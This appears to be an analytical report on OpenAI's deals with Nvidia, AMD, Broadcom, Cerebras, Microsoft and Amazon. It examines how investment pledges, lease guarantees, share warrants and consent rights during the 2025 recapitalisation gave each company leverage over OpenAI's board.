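In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI signed a letter of intent. OpenAI would deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems, and Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as each gigawatt came into use. A letter of intent usually does not commit either company to the deal.

Nvidia began to qualify its $100 billion investment plan within two months. It warned in its November filing that there was "no assurance" of a definitive agreement, according to the hardware site Wccftech. In December its finance chief, Colette Kress, told an investor conference that "we still haven't completed a definitive agreement", Fortune (2025) reported. On 1 February 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the $100 billion was "never a commitment", as reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Investment Wasn't 'a Commitment,' Nvidia's Huang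 Says* (2026). Two days later, Bloomberg's *Nvidia Nears Deal to Invest $20 Billion in OpenAI Round* (2026) put the likely investment at $20 billion. By 20 February the two companies had replaced the plan with a $30 billion share purchase tied to OpenAI's next funding round, according to eWeek's *Nvidia and OpenAI Rewrite a $100B Idea Into a $30B Bet* (2026).

Nvidia may not have paid OpenAI all of the $30 billion yet. Its accounts group its stakes in private companies together, and show that it added about $31 billion to them in the six months to July 2026. It had promised another $25 billion of equity investments that it had not yet made. Unless nearly all of the $31 billion went to OpenAI, Nvidia had not yet paid the full $30 billion. Any unpaid part would give Nvidia some of the leverage that Microsoft had in 2023, but OpenAI now has many more investors to turn to.

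Less than a third of the announced sum remained after five months of negotiation, so large announcements about OpenAI's compute warrant heavy skepticism until the companies sign a contract. Early figures can also be lower than later ones. In January 2026 Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026) valued a 750-megawatt contract at more than $10 billion. Three months later, in a filing for a stock market listing, Cerebras valued a contract for the same capacity at more than $20 billion. A company can be liable for misleading investors in such a filing, so it is better evidence than a press release or an unnamed source.

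### The Ohio guarantee

Nvidia also supported OpenAI in 2026 by guaranteeing some of its leases. SB Energy, the SoftBank subsidiary in which OpenAI has invested, will build and own a campus in Pike County, Ohio, and OpenAI has signed a 20-year lease. Nvidia (2026) announced in August that OpenAI would be the customer for all 8 gigawatts, and that Nvidia would provide credit support for the first 4.25 and invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy.

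The reported size of this deal also fell. *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) described a $250 billion guarantee for a 10-gigawatt campus, plus $350 billion of financing for chips. Three weeks later Nvidia signed a guarantee capped at $105 billion. The amount guaranteed per gigawatt barely changed, from $25 billion in the July report to $24.7 billion in the signed deal, so Nvidia seems to have reduced its exposure mainly by covering less of the site.

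Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, explained that if OpenAI defaulted or became insolvent, SB Energy would first have to look for another tenant at the same price and, if it found none, try to sell the site. Nvidia would pay only the remaining shortfall, which OpenAI would then owe to Nvidia. For example, if Nvidia had guaranteed $10 billion on one building and SB Energy could recover only $7 billion, Nvidia would pay $3 billion. OpenAI would probably struggle to repay that money after defaulting on its rent.

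Dina described the guarantee as covering the buildings' value, not OpenAI's rent. In its filing nine days later, Nvidia said the guarantee was limited to "defined portions of lease and power payments". The two accounts may be compatible if the companies measure the shortfall against those payments, but Nvidia's guarantee is more closely tied to OpenAI's rent than Dina's title suggests.

None of this has cost Nvidia anything so far. The first of nine phases should open in Nvidia's 2029 financial year, which starts in early 2028. Nvidia's exposure to each phase falls as OpenAI pays the rent. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026) reported that the limit on all Nvidia's guarantees had reached $118 billion. Kress, by then interim chief executive, said Nvidia would remain selective about such deals, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing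 Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). Nvidia could probably survive the worst case, since it made a net profit of $65.3 billion in the quarter to October alone.

In return for its support, Nvidia gets a site where OpenAI can use only Nvidia's hardware, with limited exceptions. Rooprai and Bautzer (2026) observed in *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* that paying for the infrastructure around its chips helps Nvidia create demand for them.

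### AMD, Broadcom and Cerebras

AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI chips for data centres, agreed in October 2025 to supply OpenAI with 6 gigawatts of chips. OpenAI planned to start deploying the first gigawatt, using AMD's MI450 model, in 2026. AMD gave OpenAI a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, at one cent each, rather than investing in OpenAI.

OpenAI earns these shares in tranches. According to AMD's filing, the first vests after AMD delivers the first gigawatt, and OpenAI gets all of them only if it and its authorised purchasers buy the full 6 gigawatts. AMD's share price must also reach a series of targets that rise to $600. OpenAI must also meet technical and commercial conditions before it can use the warrant. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, told investors that these conditions were meant to ensure that OpenAI's deployments succeeded, as Futuriom's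 *AMD Expands Market With OpenAI Deal* (2025) reported. No public source seems to confirm that OpenAI has earned the first tranche.

At $600 a share, the whole warrant would be worth $96 billion, almost three times the $33 billion in sales that Wall Street expected from AMD in 2025. OpenAI could sell the shares and spend the proceeds on chips. AMD's other shareholders would in effect be paying for part of OpenAI's order, because the new shares would dilute their stakes. They would gain only if the order raised AMD's value by more than enough to offset that dilution.

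Broadcom's arrangement is different because OpenAI designs the chip itself. Broadcom helps develop the systems and supplies the networking equipment that connects the chips. OpenAI (2025) announced that the two companies would deploy 10 gigawatts by the end of 2029, with the first racks due in the second half of 2026. According to Converge Digest, they did not disclose the financial terms. There is no known exchange of shares. This is the least certain of the four arrangements because outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI has firmly ordered or what it would owe if it cancelled.

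If the chip works well, OpenAI will rely less on Nvidia and can install the chip in any data centre that will accept it. But OpenAI would then depend on Broadcom for a product that nobody else sells. If the two companies stopped working together, OpenAI would keep its design, but a new partner would need a long time to turn it into working machines.

Cerebras makes unusually large chips that can process users' requests very quickly. It runs the chips for customers in data centres that it operates, so it could interrupt a service in a way that AMD and Broadcom could not. In December 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy 750 megawatts of capacity, which Cerebras is due to provide at 250 megawatts a year from 2026 to 2028. Claw Times, a news site relaying CNBC's reporting on Cerebras's filing, added that OpenAI has an option on another 1.25 gigawatts through 2030.

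Cerebras went public in May 2026. Its revenue was $193.4 million in the first quarter, according to The Energy Mag, and $180.1 million in the second, according to Sacra's *Cerebras*. A contract worth $20 billion over three years would bring in about $1.7 billion a quarter on average, so Cerebras can have recorded very little revenue from OpenAI by the end of June.

The four announcements total nearly 27 gigawatts, including the 10 in Nvidia's original plan. This total should not be added to the capacity that OpenAI has ordered from cloud companies, because the same gigawatt can be counted in one announcement as a data centre and in another as the hardware inside it. Oracle's 5 gigawatts, for example, are data centres that need chips.

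### How the money circulates

Critics call some of these deals circular, because a supplier gives a customer money that the customer then spends with the supplier. In Cerebras's case the customer provides some of the money, and the figures are public enough to follow:

1. In January 2026 OpenAI lent Cerebras $1 billion at 6 per cent interest, as Claw Times reported.
2. Cerebras uses the loan to build data centres for its chips.
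3. OpenAI pays Cerebras more than $20 billion to use the chips.
4. Cerebras pays OpenAI about $60 million a year in interest until it repays the loan.
5. As OpenAI buys more, it earns up to 33.4 million non-voting Cerebras shares, under a warrant that vests in full only if it buys 2 gigawatts.

The loan equals only a twentieth of the contract's value, so OpenAI must get nearly all the money from its customers and investors. The shares could offset more of the cost. At the same price per megawatt as the first 750 megawatts, 2 gigawatts would cost about $53 billion. At a hypothetical Cerebras share price of $200, the full warrant would be worth $6.7 billion, and OpenAI would get back about an eighth of its spending.

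If OpenAI slowed its purchases, both it and Cerebras would lose. Cerebras had a backlog of $24.6 billion at the end of 2025, much of it from OpenAI, against revenue of $510 million that year, according to MicroVentures. Few other customers could fill data centres on that scale. Cerebras's lenders would also be at risk, including Morgan Stanley, which had agreed to raise the company's credit line to as much as $850 million after the listing (SiliconANGLE (2026)). OpenAI would forfeit the shares it had not yet earned, and those it had earned would probably fall in price. It might not get its $1 billion back either. OpenAI therefore has good reason to keep Cerebras in business, but Cerebras has much more to lose.

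Nvidia's money returns to it less directly. Nvidia buys OpenAI's shares, OpenAI pays a cloud company, and the cloud company buys chips from Nvidia. Huang answered the charge of circular financing in Ohio by writing, "No. OpenAI will pay the lease" (The State of AI). That is true as long as OpenAI can pay, but some of the cash may be money that Nvidia invested.

Still, money that Nvidia invests in OpenAI and gets back as chip orders cannot explain most of Nvidia's sales. Nvidia's revenue was about $294 billion in the nine months to October 2026. Even if OpenAI had received the full $30 billion and spent it all on Nvidia chips in that period, those orders would make up about a tenth of revenue. The greater danger is that Nvidia would take several losses at once if OpenAI ran short of money. It would lose orders, its shares in OpenAI would fall in value, and it might later have to pay out in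 Ohio.

### What these companies could make the board do

None of the four companies is known to hold a consent right over OpenAI's corporate decisions or a right to choose any of its directors. Nvidia does have shares, but at OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, $30 billion would buy about 3.5 per cent of the company, far too little to dismiss a director, which takes two-thirds of the votes.

Owning part of OpenAI gives Nvidia a reason not to harm it, but a weak one compared with its interest in selling chips. Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of every dollar of sales as gross profit, so its data centre business takes about five weeks to make $30 billion of gross profit, on $40 billion of chip sales. If OpenAI's directors decided to train fewer models and make more money from the ones they had, Nvidia might welcome this as a shareholder but would probably object as a supplier.

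AMD and Cerebras have the opposite relationship with OpenAI. Their contracts give them no known claim on OpenAI's profits, and they benefit mainly when it places orders. The warrants give OpenAI a reason to keep ordering. If the sixth gigawatt of AMD's chips carried a sixth of the shares, OpenAI would give up about $16 billion by stopping at five, assuming that AMD's share price had reached $600. The shares would fail to vest without any threat from AMD. The warrants therefore make it more expensive for the board to slow down, although this is not leverage in the strict sense.

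Nvidia has the most leverage of the four, and it is becoming less dependent on OpenAI. In August 2026 Nvidia (2026) quoted Huang as saying that a year earlier "one lab alone was driving the buildout", presumably OpenAI, but that there were now many. If other AI developers will buy whatever OpenAI doesn't, Nvidia loses little by disappointing OpenAI.

Nvidia's clearest opportunity is in the second half of the Ohio campus, where it has an option to guarantee another 3.8 gigawatts "in our sole discretion". OpenAI needed a guarantor because its credit was weak, so SB Energy might be unable to finance the rest without Nvidia's help. Nvidia could decline without breaking any contract, or ask for something in return, such as a promise to use fewer of Broadcom's or AMD's chips elsewhere. There is no evidence that it has done so. OpenAI's best defence would be to improve its finances. The existing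 guarantees end once it achieves a satisfactory credit rating, and with that rating it could probably lease the remaining buildings without Nvidia.

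## The 2025 recapitalisation: Microsoft's right of consent

By the summer of 2025 OpenAI had deals for compute with Oracle, CoreWeave and Google as well as Microsoft, so Microsoft could do it less harm by withholding capacity. But OpenAI also wanted to turn its capped-profit company into one with ordinary shares, and it still needed Microsoft's approval for that.

### The 2019 approval rights

When Microsoft invested its first $1 billion, in 2019, OpenAI's for-profit arm was a limited partnership. A general partner, in this case controlled by the nonprofit, runs such a partnership, while limited partners put in money and normally stay out of its decisions. Microsoft, however, negotiated approval rights over "Major Decisions", according to an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 that GeekWire found among the Musk exhibits. These decisions included changes to the company's structure, distributions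 to partners, and any merger or dissolution.

The limited partners voted on such decisions in proportion to the money they had contributed, and approval needed a majority. Microsoft had contributed 85 per cent, so it could block anything on the list even if every other limited partner voted in favour. If its $1 billion was 85 per cent of the total, the others had contributed about $176 million between them.

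Outsiders could easily have underestimated this power at the time. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that Microsoft owned a "significant but not majority" stake in the for-profit. Both descriptions can be true, probably because the nonprofit and OpenAI's staff had claims on future profits without contributing cash as limited partners.

Michael Wetter, a corporate development executive at Microsoft, testified in a deposition that the company had no seat on OpenAI's board and "zero voting rights" there, but that its approval rights covered a conversion of the for-profit into a public benefit corporation. Microsoft could therefore stop the directors from completing a conversion, though it had no say in whether they proposed one.

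At the trial in May 2026, Wetter acknowledged that Microsoft had at one point contributed 98 per cent of the for-profit's capital and held effective approval rights over major transactions. He added that Microsoft had never rejected a request, GeekWire reported. Microsoft may still have shaped those transactions, because a company that needs someone's approval usually settles the terms before it asks. Altman had shared restructuring plans with Microsoft as early as February 2022, according to the court's January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, published by FindLaw. One aim of those plans was to remove the nonprofit from formal control.

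It is less clear why Microsoft still had a veto in 2025. Fortune (2024) put Microsoft's investments at roughly $13.75 billion. Other investors had contributed nearly $6 billion in October 2024, and SoftBank and its partners were due to add $10 billion in April 2025. If every dollar had carried the same vote, Microsoft would have had about 46 per cent, not enough to block a majority on its own.

The form of the newer investments may explain this. SoftBank's law firm, MoFo, described a purpose-built "convertible interest right", which it negotiated because OpenAI's structure did not allow ordinary venture capital terms. Such rights may not have counted as contributions until they converted into shares. Or the 2023 agreements may have put Microsoft's right on a different basis. The public record doesn't show which explanation is correct, but both companies acted as though Microsoft had a veto.

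### SoftBank's deadline

OpenAI announced in December 2024 that it would unwind the capped-profit structure, and three months later it took on a deadline for doing so. SoftBank Group's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) set out an investment of up to $40 billion in two payments. The first, of $10 billion, was due in April 2025. The second would be up to $30 billion if OpenAI recapitalised by the end of 2025, or by early 2026 in some circumstances. Otherwise, the second payment would be $10 billion.

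So $20 billion depended on the conversion, about as much as OpenAI's revenue for all of 2025. GeekWire slightly overstates the danger in reporting that none of the funding could proceed without the conversion. But Fortune (2025) reported that money from the venture capital firm Thrive and others had also been contingent on the restructuring. OpenAI could not easily replace SoftBank's money, because the most likely alternative investors also wanted the restructuring.

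SoftBank's condition was that OpenAI recapitalise its "economic waterfall", the order in which investors and the nonprofit would share its profits. According to the court's ruling, Microsoft's 2019 investment entitled it to as much as $20 billion of those profits, its 2021 investment to $12 billion and its 2023 investment to $60 billion. These add up to the $92 billion target disclosed at the Musk trial. A new investor would naturally prefer ordinary shares to a place among claims of that size.

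These contracts gave Microsoft leverage. OpenAI needed to convert to get SoftBank's full investment, and it needed Microsoft's approval to convert. Microsoft could wait and keep its existing rights while OpenAI's deadline approached.

Refusing consent would still have hurt Microsoft, leaving its largest AI partner short of cash and its own return capped. Under the old terms, Microsoft would also lose access to OpenAI's future models if OpenAI's board declared that the company had achieved AGI. *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent*, an article published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, argued that this could give OpenAI leverage in a renegotiation. But many experts would have disputed such a declaration, and Microsoft would probably have challenged it in court.

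Besides Microsoft, OpenAI had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Its original plan would have stopped the nonprofit from overseeing the business, and OpenAI changed it after "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general, according to Delaware News (2025). They used their position to keep the nonprofit in control, while Microsoft's known demands concerned its stake, compute and OpenAI's technology.

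### The threats of June 2025

The talks became public in June 2025, when the Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft wanted a larger stake than OpenAI would give. Thurrott's *OpenAI May Raise the Antitrust Weapon Against its Partner Microsoft* quoted the article as saying that OpenAI's executives had discussed a "nuclear option" of accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behaviour. Reuters' *OpenAI executives have discussed accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behavior* added that this could involve asking for a federal review of the contract and running a public campaign. ITPro's *OpenAI considered accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behavior* noted that the companies also disagreed about Microsoft's control over OpenAI's compute and products, and about OpenAI's planned $3 billion purchase of Windsurf, a coding start-up.

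All these accounts repeat the same Wall Street Journal article, which relied on unnamed sources, so they count as one piece of evidence. They describe a discussion among executives, not a decision by the board, and there is no public sign that OpenAI filed a complaint. The report is still plausible, because OpenAI had already shown it was willing to make this kind of case to officials when it gave the British competition regulator examples of how Microsoft used its position as leverage.

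Two days later the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was prepared to abandon the talks if the companies could not agree on matters such as the size of Microsoft's stake. It would then rely on its existing contract, which gave it access to OpenAI's technology until 2030 (Reuters' *Microsoft prepared to abandon high-stakes talks with OpenAI, FT reports* (2025)). Each report suited one side of the negotiation, so both may have come from people who wanted to pressure the other company.

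Microsoft's threat was the more credible of the two because Microsoft could carry it out by doing nothing, whereas OpenAI would have had to start a fight with its largest investor. A federal review could also have taken years, and OpenAI had about six months. Even a successful complaint might have changed the cloud contract without securing Microsoft's consent. A complaint would have been useful mainly for making a long stand-off more unpleasant for Microsoft, whose conduct American regulators were already studying.

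### Microsoft's stake and the rival valuations

The companies had to work out how many shares Microsoft should receive for its capped claims on OpenAI's profits. By October 2024 OpenAI had hired Goldman Sachs to advise it, and Microsoft had hired Morgan Stanley. Morgan Stanley valued OpenAI at $122 billion to $177 billion and Goldman Sachs at $353 billion, according to court filings that GeekWire reviewed.

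A likely reason Microsoft's bank chose the lower figure is that Microsoft's claim was capped, so it would make up a larger share of a less valuable company. If the claim was worth $60 billion, for example, Microsoft should get 40 per cent of the shares in an OpenAI worth $150 billion, but only 17 per cent if OpenAI was worth $353 billion. In practice Goldman Sachs would have put a higher value on the claim too, since a more successful OpenAI was more likely to pay it, but the cap limited how much higher.

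Each bank was working for a client, and neither figure matched what investors would pay. Morgan Stanley's range was well below the $260 billion valuation at which SoftBank had agreed to invest in March. By October, OpenAI's implied valuation was $500 billion.

On 11 September 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft signed a memorandum of understanding that set Microsoft's stake at 32.5 per cent and allowed 45 days to finish the terms. The memorandum was nonbinding, so Microsoft could still have withheld its consent. New investors' shares then diluted the stake to about 27 per cent by the closing on 28 October. At the new valuation the stake was worth $135 billion, which was within the range Morgan Stanley had given for the whole of OpenAI.

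Microsoft did well out of the exchange. Its old claim was by then capped at a little over $100 billion, and could be paid only from profits that OpenAI had not yet made. The part of the cap from the 2023 investment would have kept rising by 20 per cent a year, but the new shares had no cap.

It is much harder to say how much of Microsoft's stake came from its veto. Microsoft had a strong claim to a large stake anyway, and neither company has published its opening demand. At a $500 billion valuation, each percentage point was worth $5 billion, so if the veto gained Microsoft an extra four points, OpenAI's other owners gave up shares worth $20 billion for its consent.

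SoftBank paid its remaining $22.5 billion on 26 December, which took its stake to about 11 per cent (SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025)). Its co-investors provided the rest of the $40 billion.

### The agreement of 28 October 2025

In their joint statement, OpenAI and Microsoft first confirmed that Microsoft supported the recapitalisation, then listed changes to nearly every other part of their relationship.

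| Subject | Earlier terms | Terms from 28 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's financial claim | A share of profits up to a rising cap | About 27 per cent of the shares, without a cap |
| New compute | Microsoft had a right of first refusal | OpenAI can buy from anyone, but commits to a further $250 billion of Azure services |
| API | Exclusive to Azure | Exclusive to Azure until AGI, except for US national security customers |
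| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Until 2030, unless OpenAI's board declared AGI | Until 2032, including models built after AGI but excluding consumer hardware |
| Declaring AGI | OpenAI's board could do it alone | An independent expert panel must verify OpenAI's declaration |
| Products developed with other companies | Restricted | Allowed for some products, on any cloud unless they are API products |

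OpenAI could also now release some open-weight models, which other people can download and run. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to pursue AGI itself before anyone had declared AGI, it would have to stay within limits on the compute it used. These limits were far above what developers used for the leading models of the time, so they can't have constrained Microsoft much.

Microsoft gave up a right of first refusal on compute that it had often chosen not to use, and received a $250 billion order. Fortune quoted the view that exclusivity was "something it was struggling to meet anyway". The statement gave no timetable or cancellation terms for the order. Microsoft took $24.1 billion from all its agreements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026. At that rate, the order would last more than ten years.

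Anurag Rana, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, thought Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032 were the most important part of the deal, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Get 27% of OpenAI, Access to AI Models Until 2032*. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first.

Before the recapitalisation, OpenAI's directors could have ended Microsoft's access to future models by declaring AGI. Under the new terms, the panel of outside experts had to agree to any declaration, and even then Microsoft would keep the models, subject to unspecified "safety guardrails". The panel would also decide when OpenAI could stop sharing revenue with Microsoft. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* put Microsoft's share at roughly 20 per cent, or about $4 billion a year at OpenAI's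 2025 revenue. A panel is sensible because OpenAI had a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft had one to dispute it. But Transformer found it unclear how the panel would work or what definition of AGI it would use.

This is probably the concession that mattered most to OpenAI's mission, because the original clause was there to stop a single company from exploiting AGI commercially. It isn't certain that Microsoft forced the directors to weaken it, since they approved the recapitalisation unanimously and may have thought the clause unworkable by then. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, found that what was left of it appeared to end in April 2026, when the companies revised their agreement again.

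### Whether the consent right survived

Neither company has said what happened to Microsoft's approval rights. Microsoft's old vote depended on capital contributed to the capped-profit company, which OpenAI Group has replaced, so it has almost certainly ended. As an ordinary shareholder with 27 per cent, Microsoft could not block a majority vote alone. Delaware law normally requires a majority of the shares to approve a merger, so to block one Microsoft would need holders of at least another 23 per cent to vote against it or abstain.

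The memorandum with the California Attorney General gives the Foundation approval rights over some of the same decisions, including a sale of the company or its material assets. It doesn't mention any such rights for Microsoft, but this is weak evidence that Microsoft has none, because the attorney general was protecting a charity and had little reason to list investors' rights.

Microsoft could also have kept a narrower right through a private shareholders' agreement or a special class of shares. OpenAI wrote in its public account of its structure that all equity holders own "the same type of traditional stock". But Donovan reported in *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation* that the company's certificate of incorporation authorises about 5.5 billion preferred shares in several series. SoftBank's investment was due to become preferred shares, whose holders would get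 their money back first if someone bought the company. Preferred shares often carry a separate vote on mergers or on new shares that would rank above them, but it isn't public whether OpenAI's do, or whether Microsoft owns any.

If OpenAI lists on the stock market, its prospectus should show what rights Microsoft kept, since a prospectus normally has to describe any special rights that large investors hold. OpenAI confidentially submitted a draft in June 2026 (Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). Until a public version appears, the most likely answer is that Microsoft lost its general veto and may have kept some ordinary investor protections.

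### Whether OpenAI's other suppliers helped

Adding compute suppliers did not remove Microsoft's veto over OpenAI's conversion, because the veto came from an investment agreement. OpenAI would have needed Microsoft's approval even if it had rented every chip from Oracle. A board that wants to be free of a supplier has to review all its agreements with that company, including those unrelated to compute.

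The new contracts with other suppliers may even have strengthened Microsoft's veto, because each large order made a refusal more damaging to OpenAI. In July 2025, during the negotiations, OpenAI and Oracle announced the agreement that reportedly committed OpenAI to more than $300 billion of purchases. OpenAI could only pay bills on that scale by raising money from investors, and the investors wanted the conversion.

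The other suppliers arguably still got OpenAI better terms. If Azure had been its only source of compute, Microsoft could have refused consent while slowing down new data centres, and OpenAI might have had to settle quickly. With Oracle and CoreWeave building for it, OpenAI could keep growing while it negotiated. *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent* similarly argued that OpenAI's rising valuation and new investors had given it more power over Microsoft.

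The October terms partly support this view. OpenAI gained most clearly on new compute, where it had other suppliers, and conceded most on technology rights and the AGI clause, where it had no alternative to Microsoft. But since 2024 Microsoft had been reluctant to build all of OpenAI's data centres, so it might have given up its right of first refusal even if OpenAI had bargained badly. The API terms don't fit the pattern either, because Microsoft kept the API exclusive to Azure for nearly all customers even though Amazon or Google could have run it.

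The $250 billion order is the hardest term to interpret, because it may have been partly a payment for Microsoft's consent. OpenAI needed far more compute than any one company could supply, and might have bought much of it from Microsoft anyway. But it committed to the order in the same agreement that secured Microsoft's support for the conversion, and the total was close to the reported value of its Oracle contract. If the order was partly a payment for consent, Microsoft's veto increased OpenAI's commitment to Azure just as OpenAI became free to buy elsewhere.

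## Amazon's investment and the end of Azure exclusivity

The October 2025 agreement let OpenAI buy new compute from anyone. Six days later, OpenAI signed a contract with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business and Azure's largest competitor. OpenAI (2025) announced that it would spend $38 billion over seven years, mostly to use hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips in Amazon's data centres. Amazon aimed to have all the capacity running by the end of 2026. The contract averages about $5.4 billion a year, and its total is less than a sixth of what OpenAI had just promised to spend on Azure.

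Microsoft had no obvious grounds to object, because its remaining exclusivity covered the API, and OpenAI wanted Amazon's chips to run ChatGPT and train new models. Amazon already offered OpenAI's open-weight models, but not OpenAI's best models, through Bedrock, its service for renting AI models to other companies. The next agreement between OpenAI and Amazon came much closer to the business that Microsoft had reserved for Azure.

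### The February 2026 agreement

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a much larger deal with four main parts:

- Amazon would invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, starting with $15 billion. The other $35 billion depended on conditions.
- OpenAI would buy another $100 billion of AWS services over eight years, including about 2 gigawatts of Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip.
- AWS would be the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses that use teams of AI agents.
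- The two companies would build a "Stateful Runtime Environment" for agents, which would use OpenAI's models and be available through Bedrock.

Amazon and OpenAI had been in contact for years. GeekWire reported that Amazon's filing mentions a confidentiality agreement from May 2023, six months before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. GeekWire suggested that Microsoft's exclusive rights were one reason a deal took so long.

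Trainium may be much cheaper than the alternatives. If the whole $100 billion paid for 2 gigawatts over eight years, OpenAI would pay about $6 billion a year per gigawatt, less than half the average price of its Oracle contract. The real difference is probably smaller, because Amazon will not deliver all the chips at the start. It expected to begin delivering Trainium4, the newest version, in 2027.

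Trainium costs less, but only AWS offers it, so the more software OpenAI adapts to these chips, the harder it will be to leave AWS. OpenAI also agreed to buy more from Amazon the same day it obtained Amazon's investment, the combination that worried FTC staff.

### The conditions on $35 billion

Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2026) includes the letter that governs the second part of the investment. Amazon could buy the remaining shares at any time. It had to buy them all if OpenAI listed on an American stock market or reached a milestone that Amazon redacted. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026), the milestone was technological. Some journalists guessed it was AGI, but Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was not making new deals "that stop when AGI gets reached".

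Even then, Amazon did not have to pay if OpenAI was insolvent or had signed an agreement to sell itself. Amazon redacted two other conditions about the companies' commercial agreements and another about certain "specified events". The commitment would end at the end of 2028, or earlier if either company validly terminated their collaboration agreement.

These terms gave Amazon the kind of leverage that Microsoft had in 2023, when it had paid only a fraction of its promised $10 billion. If OpenAI's directors had abandoned the joint agent product because they thought it unsafe, and that had let Amazon terminate the collaboration, OpenAI could have lost $35 billion of investment as well as sales. The collaboration agreement is not public, so it is hard to tell how likely this was. OpenAI had some protection because it could ask a court to make Amazon pay if all the conditions were met, and Amazon's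 parent company guaranteed the money.

This leverage lasted only about five months. PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* reported that Amazon disclosed the final payment on 31 July 2026. Drecksler (2026), in *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment*, reported that Amazon paid the last two instalments, $13.7 billion between April and June and $21.3 billion in July. Amazon did not disclose what prompted them. The milestone would normally have required Amazon to buy all the remaining shares at once, so it may have chosen to make at least the first payment early. It might also have been waiting for a regulator to approve the rest.

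Amazon's $50 billion investment buys just under 6 per cent of OpenAI at the $852 billion valuation. Without Amazon's votes, the other shareholders could still reach the two-thirds needed to dismiss a director, so the stake gives Amazon little direct power over the board. However, Amazon holds preferred shares and signed an investors' rights agreement and a separate "investment letter". Neither document is public, and either could contain a consent right.

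Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic, which trains its models on Amazon's Trainium chips. If Amazon fell out with OpenAI, Anthropic might well take some of the chips meant for OpenAI. A threat by Amazon to slow OpenAI's Trainium deliveries would therefore be more credible than a similar threat from Oracle, which has few other customers of that size. There is no public sign so far that Amazon has made such a threat.

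### Stateless and stateful products

Microsoft and OpenAI responded to the Amazon deal the same day with a joint statement. According to GeekWire, they said Azure remained the exclusive cloud for "stateless" OpenAI APIs. The October announcement had reserved API products in general for Azure, so the new wording seemed to allow other clouds to offer APIs that were not stateless.

A stateless API keeps no record of a conversation between requests. If a shop uses one to answer customers' questions, its software has to send the model the whole conversation every time a customer writes. A stateful system stores the conversation, along with files, permissions and unfinished tasks. It might spend hours handling a refund, checking the shop's records and emailing the warehouse. OpenAI's *Introducing the Stateful Runtime Environment for Agents in Amazon Bedrock* (2026) presented the new product as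 a way to run such long, multi-step work reliably.

This technical difference is real, but it is a poor way to divide business between two clouds, because an agent still sends the model text and receives a reply at each step. OpenAI could argue that Amazon's customers were buying the memory and tools around the model and never called the model directly, while Microsoft could argue that the product was a stateless API with some storage attached. Both descriptions would be reasonable, and the contract that might have settled the matter is confidential.

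GeekWire reported that OpenAI would continue to host Frontier on Azure, with Amazon acting only as a distributor. But OpenAI announced that Amazon's Trainium chips would support demand for Frontier and other products. Any part of Frontier that ran on Trainium would be in Amazon's data centres.

The joint statement added that collaborations like this one "were always contemplated under our agreements". Within three weeks there were reports that Microsoft was considering a lawsuit.

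### The reported threat to sue

The reports are all based on one Financial Times article of 18 March 2026. Reuters summarised it that day but could not verify it, and Claims Journal (2026) republished the Reuters text. Techzine, The American Bazaar and TechSpot also retold the Financial Times's account, so the agreement among these reports does not corroborate it.

According to these summaries, Microsoft was considering legal action against both OpenAI and Amazon. TechSpot quoted the newspaper's unnamed source: "We know our contract, and we'll sue them if they breach it". The American Bazaar reported that Microsoft's executives thought the plan was unworkable and would violate at least the spirit of the contract. That claim is weaker than an allegation of clear breach, and it fits the vagueness of the stateless distinction.

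The summaries differ on which product caused the dispute. Reuters emphasised Frontier, while TechSpot focused on the Stateful Runtime Environment. Both products were part of the same agreement, so Microsoft may have objected to both. BTW Media pointed out that the $50 billion was Amazon's investment, although some accounts implied that it was a cloud contract Microsoft was challenging. BTW Media also found no sign that Microsoft had filed a lawsuit.

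The timing would have made the threat effective. Amazon's first $15 billion was due on 31 March, less than two weeks after the article appeared, and OpenAI was still finishing the funding round. A lawsuit might have worried the other investors. If it had forced OpenAI and Amazon to end their collaboration, Amazon would no longer have had to invest the remaining $35 billion.

The redacted "specified events" may have increased the danger. Under Amazon's letter, these events can begin and later end, and OpenAI had to report them within two business days of its senior managers learning of them. A lawsuit or court order would fit that description, but so would many other things.

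Suppose the directors saw a one in five chance that a lawsuit would cost OpenAI the $35 billion. Their expected loss would be $7 billion, so it would be worth giving Microsoft up to that amount to avoid the risk. Microsoft would have risked comparatively little by suing, because it could keep supplying OpenAI during the case. But it owned about a quarter of OpenAI, so a lawsuit would have damaged its own investment. It would also have had to ask a court to enforce an exclusive contract while competition regulators were interested in its cloud business.

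Microsoft's leverage in November 2023 came from compute and its offer to hire OpenAI's staff, but by March 2026 it came from contractual control over where OpenAI could sell its products. OpenAI could buy chips from half a dozen companies, but Microsoft could still delay a product that OpenAI wanted to sell through one of them.

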